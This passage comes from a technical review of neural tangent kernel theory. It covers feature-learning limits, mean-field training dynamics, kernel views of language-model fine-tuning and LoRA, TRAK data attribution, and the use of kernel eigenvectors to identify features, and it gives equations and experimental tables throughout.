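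*Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the classification to adaptive optimisers such as Adam. For these optimisers, the alternative to feature learning is an "operator regime", a non-linear version of the kernel regime in which pretraining still has no benefit. Even without feature learning, the limit for models trained with Adam is therefore not ordinary kernel gradient descent.

### Solving for the kernel and the outputs together

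Deep non-linear networks also have a feature-learning limit, but it is hard to compute. According to Bordelon and Pehlevan, the exact method of Yang and Hu takes time that grows exponentially with the number of training steps. Bordelon and Pehlevan instead use dynamical mean-field theory, which describes each layer by the behaviour of one typical unit.

It works with two kernels per layer. The feature kernel Φ is the average, over the units of a layer, of the product of their activations on two examples at two times. The gradient kernel G is the same average for the backpropagated gradients. The tangent kernel is the sum over layers of Φ for one layer times G for the next. The value h that enters the activation of a typical unit obeys

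h(x, t) = u(x, t) + γ₀ ∫₀ᵗ Σⱼ [A(x, xⱼ; t, s) + Δⱼ(s) Φ(x, xⱼ; t, s)] g(xⱼ, s) ds,

where A and Φ belong to the layer below. The first term, u, is the signal that arrives through the initial weights. It is Gaussian, and its covariance is Φ. The integral is what training has added. Δⱼ is minus the loss derivative on example j, g is the gradient at the unit, and A corrects for the fact that the forward and backward passes use the same initial matrix. A matching equation describes the gradients.

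The kernels determine how units behave, and averages over units determine the kernels. The numerical method therefore goes round in a loop:

1. Guess Φ and G for all pairs of examples and times.
2. Combine them into the tangent kernel, and use the output equation to find the errors Δ.
3. Draw many random units with the covariances from the guess, and follow each one through training.
4. Average over these units to get new kernels, and repeat until the kernels stop changing.

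The constant γ₀ is the feature-learning strength that also appears in the infinite transformers, and γ₀ = 1 gives the same limit as muP. In the linear example, the kernel is 2√(1 + γ₀²f²), so the NTK parameterisation at width m corresponds to γ₀ = 1/√m.

Bordelon and Pehlevan compared the theory with a tanh network with three hidden layers, trained on ten CIFAR-10 images. At widths of about 500 and above, the predicted feature and gradient kernels matched those of real networks almost perfectly. In a linear network with five hidden layers, 100 examples and γ₀ = 1, the full theory tracked the training loss, but the fixed kernel and the first-order correction did not. They also trained convolutional networks with 250 and 500 channels on two classes of CIFAR-10. At the same γ₀, the loss and the last layer's kernel evolved almost identically at both widths.

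The method requires heavy computation because its kernels link every pair of examples at every pair of times. For N examples and T steps, it stores matrices with N²T² entries and needs about N³T³ operations. The table gives the memory and computation required for 1,000 examples, 1,000 steps and a network of width 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

| Method | Numbers to store | Operations to obtain the kernels |
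|---|---|---|
| Training the network itself | 10⁶ | 10¹² |
| Fixed kernel | 10⁶ | 10⁶ |
| First-order correction | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ |
| Full mean-field theory | 10¹² | 10¹⁸ |

Here the theory requires a million times more compute than the training run it describes. It requires less compute than training only if the network's width is much larger than the number of examples times the number of training steps. So far it has been useful for explaining trends and for small problems with exact solutions.

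The derivation uses methods from physics that are not fully rigorous, and it assumes that N and T stay fixed as the width grows. It works for any differentiable loss, including cross-entropy, over a fixed training time. Bordelon and Pehlevan extend it to convolutions, momentum and weight decay, but not to batch normalisation or attention. Later work by Bordelon and colleagues on infinite transformers adds attention.

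With weight decay, the theory leads back to kernel regression. If multiplying all parameters by c multiplies the output by c^k, as in a ReLU network without biases, training settles at

f(x) = K(x, X) (K + λkI)⁻¹ y,

where λ is the weight decay coefficient and K is the kernel at the end of training. The fixed-kernel model then has the right form but the wrong kernel, and finding the right one means solving the whole training problem.

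### Theorems for general architectures

The broadest theorem about training with batch normalisation or attention concerns a fixed kernel. *Tensor Programs IIb* (Yang and Littwin, 2021) covers any network built from matrix multiplications, functions applied to each coordinate and averages over coordinates. It proves that, as the width of such a network grows, stochastic gradient descent in the NTK parameterisation converges to gradient descent with the limiting NTK. This extends Yang's result for initialisation to an entire training run of fixed length.

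The proof treats the entire training run as one long computation and tracks the distribution of the coordinates of every vector in it. This is difficult because training uses both a weight matrix W and its transpose. A gradient passes backwards through Wᵀ and changes an earlier layer, and the next forward pass multiplies that change by W. If W has independent entries of variance 1/m, W Wᵀx is x plus Gaussian noise. Treating the forward and backward matrices as independent would leave only the noise and lose the earlier layer's contribution to learning. Yang had shown that assuming independence still gives the correct kernel at initialisation if the output weights have mean zero, are independent of all other weights and appear nowhere else in the network.

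Despite its generality, the theorem has several limits when applied to practical networks. It assumes that the depth, the data and the number of steps stay fixed as the width grows. Attention fits the framework only if its scores are divided by the head size d rather than √d. With batch normalisation, the kernel still depends on the examples' batches as well as the examples themselves. Yang and Littwin also point out that with momentum or weight decay the kernel generally changes from step to step, even at infinite width, and nearly all practical training uses at least one of these.

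| Theory | Kind of result | Batch normalisation | Attention | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy, Huang and Yau | error bound | no | no | no |
| Expansion in 1/m, Golikov and colleagues | approximation, based on a conjecture | no | no | no |
| Classification, Yang and Hu | exact limits | no | no | yes |
| Fixed-kernel theorem, Yang and Littwin | exact limit | yes | yes, with division by d | yes |
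| Mean-field theory, Bordelon and Pehlevan | numerical procedure for a limit | no | in later work | yes |

Every "yes" for cross-entropy applies to a fixed training time, so none of these results covers logits that grow without bound. Yang and Hu expect their method for deriving limits to work for practically any architecture, and they define muP for general architectures, but their proof of the classification does not cover general architectures.

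### What a fixed kernel provides

A fixed kernel gives the final predictor in closed form, and its eigenvalues can be used before training to identify which targets will be easy to learn. Lavie and colleagues note that this spectral analysis remains relevant when features change, but with a kernel that adapts to the target. A theory must therefore predict the adapted kernel before it can use its eigenvalues.

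*Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (Whittle, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues, 2026) identifies another property that is lost when the kernel changes. A large network can fit its training data with infinitely many parameter settings. In the kernel regime, gradient flow on squared loss converges to the one closest to the initial parameters θ₀. A penalty on ‖θ − θ₀‖² selects the same one as its strength goes to zero, so it can limit the fitting of noisy labels without changing which of these solutions training favours. The same penalty corresponds to a Gaussian process prior, a probability distribution over functions that is known before training and provides uncertainty estimates.

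They prove that this breaks down when features change. Their smallest example is f = θ₁θ₂x with one training example, x = 1 and y = 1, which any point on the curve θ₁θ₂ = 1 fits. Starting from (1, 0), gradient flow keeps θ₁² − θ₂² constant and ends at (1.27, 0.79). With an arbitrarily weak penalty on the distance from the start, the parameters continue along the curve to its closest point to the start, (1.38, 0.72). With weak weight decay towards zero, they go to (1, 1). All three parameter settings compute the same function here, but in a larger network, settings that agree on the training data can disagree on new inputs.

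Whittle and colleagues propose measuring distance along the curved surface on which training moves instead of in a straight line. A penalty on this distance doesn't bias gradient flow, and it reduces to the usual penalty when the kernel is fixed. They also derive a matching prior that generalises the Gaussian process. Computing distances along the surface is infeasible for large networks, so they use the squared length of the training path instead, which can be added up during training. Under exact gradient flow, penalising the path length is equivalent to stopping early.

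Their proofs assume that the singular values of the Jacobian stay between two positive constants near every parameter setting that fits the data. As printed, the assumption fails even for the model θ₁θ₂x, whose gradient grows without limit along the curve of solutions. It also fails for scale-invariant weights, whose gradient grows without limit as they shrink. The assumption is more plausible if it only has to hold near the path that training takes. Cross-entropy with one-hot targets is a harder case, because training has no end point from which to measure a distance.

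## Kernels taken from pretrained networks

The empirical NTK can be computed at any weights. At random initial weights, it reflects only the architecture and the inputs, but after pretraining it also reflects the features the network has learned. The pretrained kernel can therefore closely describe a short stretch of further training even when the initial kernel describes the network poorly.

For example, the kernel of the two-layer linear network under muP is 2√(1 + f²), where f is the output. Pretraining that takes the output from 0 to 10 raises the kernel from 2 to 20.1. Fine-tuning to a new target of 10.5 then raises it by only 5%. But if the new target is −10, the output must pass through zero, so the kernel falls to 2 and climbs back to 20.1. Comparing the kernel only before and after fine-tuning would miss this tenfold change.

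Starting with an output close to the target helps because a small initial error can lead to lazy training. Ordinary training rarely starts with a small error, as Liu and colleagues objected, but fine-tuning can, because pretraining has already moved the output towards the targets.

### Conditions for kernel behaviour

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, turn this idea into a theorem. They distinguish two ways to make a classifier from a pretrained language model. Standard fine-tuning adds a new output layer and trains the whole network. Prompt-based fine-tuning presents the task as filling in a missing word, which the model learned to do in pretraining. To classify a film review, for example, one appends "It was" and a blank, then compares the model's logits for "great" and "terrible".

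"A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning" calls a task natural if the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, measured before fine-tuning, goes to zero on every example as the pretrained model gets wider. An infinitely wide model would then solve the task without fine-tuning. For natural tasks, the paper proves that prompt-based fine-tuning follows the kernel at the pretrained weights over any fixed number of steps. Each weight update is proportional to the loss derivative, and so is the first-order change in the output. The second-order change is proportional to the derivative's square, so it becomes negligible by comparison. The theorem also covers parameterisations in which pretraining learns features. A model with a new, randomly initialised output layer can't meet the condition, because its initial errors don't shrink with width.

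The evidence that real tasks are natural is weak. Malladi and colleagues compared RoBERTa, a language model that fills in missing words, at widths of 768 and 1,024. The average loss derivative was lower in the wider model on four of nine tasks, higher on three and the same on two. The wider model is also deeper, so the four decreases may not come from width.

### Accuracy on 14 tasks

They then fine-tuned the smaller model, which has 125 million parameters, on 14 text classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. The kernel model used the empirical NTK at the pretrained weights, and its output was a correction to the pretrained model's logits. The table gives test accuracy in percent for 64 examples per class and training by stochastic gradient descent. In runs without a prompt, the new output layer started from weights already fitted to the frozen features.

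| Task | Fine-tuned, prompt | Kernel, prompt | Fine-tuned, no prompt | Kernel, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 89.7 | 89.2 | 85.6 | 77.7 |
| CR (customer reviews) | 94.3 | 93.7 | 92.7 | 82.6 |
| Subj (subjective or objective) | 92.9 | 91.4 | 92.6 | 90.1 |
| AG News (topic) | 86.8 | 85.6 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 72.8 | 67.3 | 65.4 | 54.4 |
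| MNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 68.7 | 60.4 | 50.0 | 42.6 |
| SNLI (as MNLI) | 77.3 | 65.5 | 61.9 | 50.1 |
| TREC (type of question) | 93.2 | 77.8 | 86.8 | 81.9 |

With a prompt, the kernel nearly matches fine-tuning on reviews, subjectivity and news topics, but falls well short on TREC, MNLI and SNLI. Malladi and colleagues attribute the gap to the prompts. The TREC prompt adds only a colon, and the MNLI and SNLI prompts ungrammatically put "Maybe" between two sentences. They also conclude that kernels with a prompt consistently do better than kernels without one, though TREC is an exception.

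An experiment with 16 examples per class supports the explanation. Removing the words "It was" from the SST-2 prompt, which left only the blank, reduced the accuracy of fine-tuning from 89.0% to 88.1% but that of the kernel from 88.3% to 78.3%. The kernel's features are fixed, so it can't adapt them to an awkward prompt as fine-tuning can.

More data also tends to favour fine-tuning. When the number of examples per class rose from 16 to 512, the kernel did worse relative to fine-tuning on nine of the 14 tasks. On MNLI, the gap grew from 6 to 11 points. The good matches therefore come mostly from small datasets, where the network has little to learn beyond what pretraining provided.

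Most practitioners fine-tune with Adam, whose early steps depend mainly on the signs of the gradient's entries. Malladi and colleagues derive a kernel for this sign-based training, ∇f(x) · sign(∇f(x′)), and prove that it describes the training whenever the network stays close to its linearisation. The kernel is not symmetric in x and x′, which makes it harder to fit. On TREC with 64 examples per class it reached 21.0%, whereas a symmetric version that takes the sign of both gradients reached 82.0%. On most other tasks the two versions gave similar results.

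### Did the kernel stay fixed?

Similar accuracy does not prove that fine-tuning followed the kernel, so Malladi and colleagues ran two direct tests. In the first, they put the fine-tuned weights into the network's first-order expansion around the pretrained weights. On SST-2 with Adam and 64 examples per class, the pretrained model scored 79.0%, the expansion 88.6% and the fine-tuned network 89.3%. The expansion accounts for 93% of the improvement. On MNLI it accounts for only 35%, and with 16 examples per class the expansion scored below the pretrained model.

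The second test measured how much the entries of the kernel matrix changed between the start and end of fine-tuning, relative to their size. Malladi and colleagues counted the kernel as fixed if the average relative change was below 2.0. This threshold is very loose, because a kernel whose entries all doubled would have a value of 1 and pass. With stochastic gradient descent and 64 examples per class, the change was 0.66 on SST-2 and 9.63 on TREC. SNLI also passed clearly, at 0.75, although the kernel model trailed fine-tuning by 12 points there. The test therefore identifies extreme cases like TREC but doesn't separate the other successes from the failures. It also compares only the start and end of fine-tuning, so it would miss a kernel that changed and then returned to its initial state.

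Eight of the 14 tasks consistently showed kernel behaviour by the combined criteria of Malladi and colleagues, who set the thresholds by hand and advise readers to look at the underlying numbers. Those numbers support the linear expansion on several tasks, but even on SST-2 the kernel entries changed by about two thirds on average. Part of that change could be in the kernel's scale, which affects training speed more than the predictions.

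On AG News, the kernel did well but fine-tuning with Adam failed the expansion test, which shows that a kernel can solve a task even when fine-tuning doesn't follow it. Malladi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning with a very small learning rate would also have solved the task, but that the search for the best accuracy selected a larger rate with more complicated dynamics.

### Low-rank fine-tuning

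LoRA, a popular way to fine-tune large models with few trainable parameters, freezes each weight matrix W and adds a trainable product BA, where B has k columns and A has k rows. B starts with random entries and A starts at zero. If G is the gradient of the output with respect to W on some input, the gradient with respect to A is BᵀG, and the gradient with respect to B is GAᵀ, which is zero at the start. The initial kernel therefore depends only on BᵀG, a random projection of G. Random projections approximately preserve inner products, so Malladi and colleagues conclude that for large enough k, LoRA has nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning.

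Their experiments used k = 8. For a single weight matrix and a gradient of rank one, the squared length after projection then has a typical relative error of √(2/8), or 50%, though errors in different matrices partly cancel. The kernel can also change because B has a gradient once A has moved away from zero, which adds a second term to the kernel. This happens even if the output is exactly linear in W, because the output still depends on the product of A and B, as in the two-layer linear network. The second term is small only while A remains small compared with B.

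Malladi and colleagues found that full and low-rank fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on several tasks, and so did the kernels of the two methods. They think the theorem explains LoRA's success only where full fine-tuning shows kernel behaviour.

### Proving or assuming a fixed kernel

Two papers from 2026 base further conclusions on a nearly fixed kernel. In *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, Sun and Raskutti (2026) prove that the kernel of a wide enough transformer stays stable during fine-tuning. They assume squared loss, attention scores divided by the head size d, a learning rate of order 1/m for width m, and a kernel matrix of full rank, but they don't require the pretrained model to be nearly perfect on the new task. Under these assumptions, the network differs from its linearisation by about 1/√m.

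They use this to explain why two to five epochs are usually enough, by extending the spectral argument for early stopping to fine-tuning. The best stopping time depends on the eigenvalues, the noise and the size of the change fine-tuning has to make. The theorem bounds the mean squared error at that time by a constant times 1/√N, where N is the number of training examples.

The theorem probably doesn't describe a kernel with learned features. Sun and Raskutti state that the form of their limiting kernel depends on the network's structure and not on the training data, whereas a kernel reshaped by pretraining would depend on the pretraining data. Their scaling also matches the standard parameterisation at its largest stable learning rate, where the kernel of an infinitely wide network stays fixed from random initialisation. If pretraining used the same scaling, it would also have left the kernel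 almost unchanged.

The linearisation has also been applied to task arithmetic, in which one adds the weight changes from several fine-tuning runs to a single pretrained model. In a linear model, adding weight changes adds the changes in output. The combined model can then do two tasks if the weight change for each has little effect on the outputs for the other's inputs. If the kernel changes during fine-tuning, the changes in output no longer simply add up.

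Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, need a weaker assumption. Their method chooses which worked solutions from a strong model to use for training a weaker one. It favours solutions that the student can learn quickly, where the speed is

ρ = ‖∇L‖² / L

for training loss L. Under gradient flow the loss falls at the relative rate ρ. LARK estimates ρ from the student's predictions before fine-tuning, on the assumption that it never falls below some fixed fraction κ of its initial value. The paper justifies this by lazy fine-tuning and also reports an empirical check.

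A fixed kernel is not enough to keep ρ high under cross-entropy. For one example with kernel value k and probability p of the correct answer,

ρ = k (1 − p)² / (−log p).

This falls from 0.36k at p = 0.5 to 0.010k at p = 0.99, so κ can be at most 0.028 for a run that reaches p = 0.99. LARK outperformed other selection methods in the paper's experiments, but a ranking of solutions can be useful even if the kernel changes. The initial ranking could then become outdated, and one could recompute it at a later checkpoint.

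### Data attribution with TRAK

Data attribution estimates how training examples influence a model's output without retraining the model for every possible change to its training set. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) does this with a calculation on a linear model.

They linearise the network at its final weights θ*, using the output f = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct class. Cross-entropy is then log(1 + exp(−f)) for any number of classes, so the linearised problem is a logistic regression with the gradients of f as its inputs. Statisticians have long had a formula for the effect of removing one example from a logistic regression, based on a single step of Newton's method. Park and colleagues simplify it to

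score of example i = φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ (1 − pᵢ).

Here φ(z) is the gradient of f at θ* for the test example z, randomly projected to a few thousand dimensions or fewer. The vector φᵢ is the projected gradient for training example i, and the rows of Φ are the φᵢ. The factor 1 − pᵢ is the size of the loss derivative. The original formula also contains the softmax Hessian pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), but leaving it out made little difference.

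Suppose the gradients are one-dimensional. The test example has gradient 1, and two training examples have gradients 2 and 1 and probabilities 0.9 and 0.6. Then ΦᵀΦ is 5, and the scores are (2/5) × 0.1 = 0.04 and (1/5) × 0.4 = 0.08. The second example's score is twice as high, despite its smaller gradient, because the model has fitted it less well.

Park and colleagues average the two parts of the formula over several networks trained on random subsets of the data, multiply the averages, and set small scores to zero. To test the scores, they trained networks on 100 random halves of the training set. For each half, they predicted the output on a test example by adding up the scores of the training examples in that half. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs, averaged over test examples, with the number of trained networks in brackets. Datamodels are scores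 fitted directly to the results of thousands of retraining runs.

| Dataset and network | TRAK | Influence functions | Datamodels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 0.271 (20) | 0.037 (1) | 0.199 (5,000) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.188 (100) | 0.037 (20) | 0.145 (30,000) |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.416 (10) | 0.114 (1) | 0.344 (20,000) |

In 2023, TRAK was much better than the other methods for the compute it used, but its correlations are modest. A correlation of 0.271 means the scores explain about 7% of the variation in rank. Park and colleagues could compute influence functions, which use the Hessian of the loss, only for the last layer, so that comparison is also somewhat uneven.

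The scores were better at finding groups of important examples. In a model that matches images with captions, removing the 400 highest-scoring examples for a given pair, under 0.5% of the data, lowered the similarity of that pair by 0.36 after retraining, compared with 0.11 when the 400 most similar examples were removed. In a language model fine-tuned on short texts about facts, removing the texts that TRAK selected reduced accuracy on the corresponding questions by 34%, compared with 12% when the texts that state those facts were removed.

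TRAK uses the kernel at the end of training, so it doesn't need the kernel to stay fixed from the start. Its scores still depend on how long the networks were trained. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.100 with networks trained for one epoch, 0.204 after five and 0.308 after 25. This fits the other evidence that kernels continue to improve during training.

The kernel causes errors in TRAK's scores when it depends on which examples the network was trained on. Removing an example can change the features of a retrained network, and with them the gradients of all the other examples. TRAK's formula holds those gradients fixed, so it misses the example's contribution to feature learning. Averaging over networks trained on different subsets makes the scores less dependent on any one kernel, but it doesn't add the missing effect. The scores also rely on the assumption that the effects of examples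 add up, which can cause other errors. That assumption can't explain the whole shortfall, since datamodels rely on it too and can outperform TRAK when they use enough retraining runs.

TRAK's best correlation was on QNLI, where each retrained network starts from the same pretrained weights and probably stays closer to θ* than a network trained from scratch. However, Malladi and colleagues found no consistent kernel behaviour on some tasks, including QNLI. The two results are compatible because a linear model can be useful at the final weights without being useful at the pretrained weights. The experiments also used different models and amounts of data.

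### Finding features in the kernel's eigenvectors

*Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) uses the kernel to look for the features inside a trained network. An eigenvector of the Gram matrix assigns one number to each example, and so does a feature such as "the next word is a noun". Lin tests whether the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues match such features.

The first test used a network with one hidden layer that adds two numbers a and b modulo 29. Earlier work had established that the hidden layer computes sine and cosine waves in a and b, and that the output layer combines them into waves in a + b and a − b. Each of these four families has 28 members. The kernel's spectrum has two distinct blocks of 56 eigenvalues each, and the eigenvectors of each block span two of the families. On a scale where 28 is a perfect match, the first block scored 27.5 for the waves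 in a, and the second scored 26.5 for the waves in a + b. Random vectors scored about 1.8.

Only the second block is evidence of learning. The first block already matches the waves in a and b when the weights are still random, because the hidden layer's part of the kernel is zero unless two inputs share a value of a or b. The second block matches the waves in a + b poorly at first, but the match improves during training, most quickly around the time the network begins to solve unseen examples.

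A small transformer trained on the same problem uses only a few frequencies, which differ from one training run to another. In a run with two frequencies, the leading eigenvectors of the kernels for individual layers matched the waves at those frequencies with scores of 3.86 to 3.97 out of 4. The architecture alone can't explain this match, because it doesn't determine which frequencies a run uses.

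Lin then applied the method to Gemma-3-270M, a language model with 270 million parameters, using 1,024 short passages from children's stories. The features were 14 grammatical properties of the word the model predicts next. For each feature, Lin selected the best eigenvector on half of the passages and tested it on the other half. Lin compared this method with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a layer's activations vary most. The score is the probability that a random passage with the feature ranks above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

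The eigenvectors did better on 13 of the 14 features, and their average advantage across all 14 was 0.034. They scored 0.80 against 0.72 for plural words, and 0.99 against 0.96 for nouns. Part of the advantage may come from the choice of features. The tangent kernel contains gradients of the model's output, which relate directly to predicting the next word, whereas activations in a middle layer also carry information that the model doesn't use for that prediction.

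Lin states that none of these networks is in the lazy regime. The method doesn't require that regime, because it describes a network at one checkpoint and doesn't predict how it trains. If the kernel changes with further training, the eigenvectors just have to be recomputed. In the addition experiments, the change in the kernel also shows when the network acquires a feature.

The interpretation of the eigenvectors is less certain. A large eigenvalue means that a small gradient step can easily change the output along that eigenvector, but the network may not rely on the matching feature for its current predictions. In the addition networks, the known algorithm provides evidence that it does. For Gemma there is no known algorithm to compare with, and Lin did not test whether altering one of these directions changes the model's behaviour.
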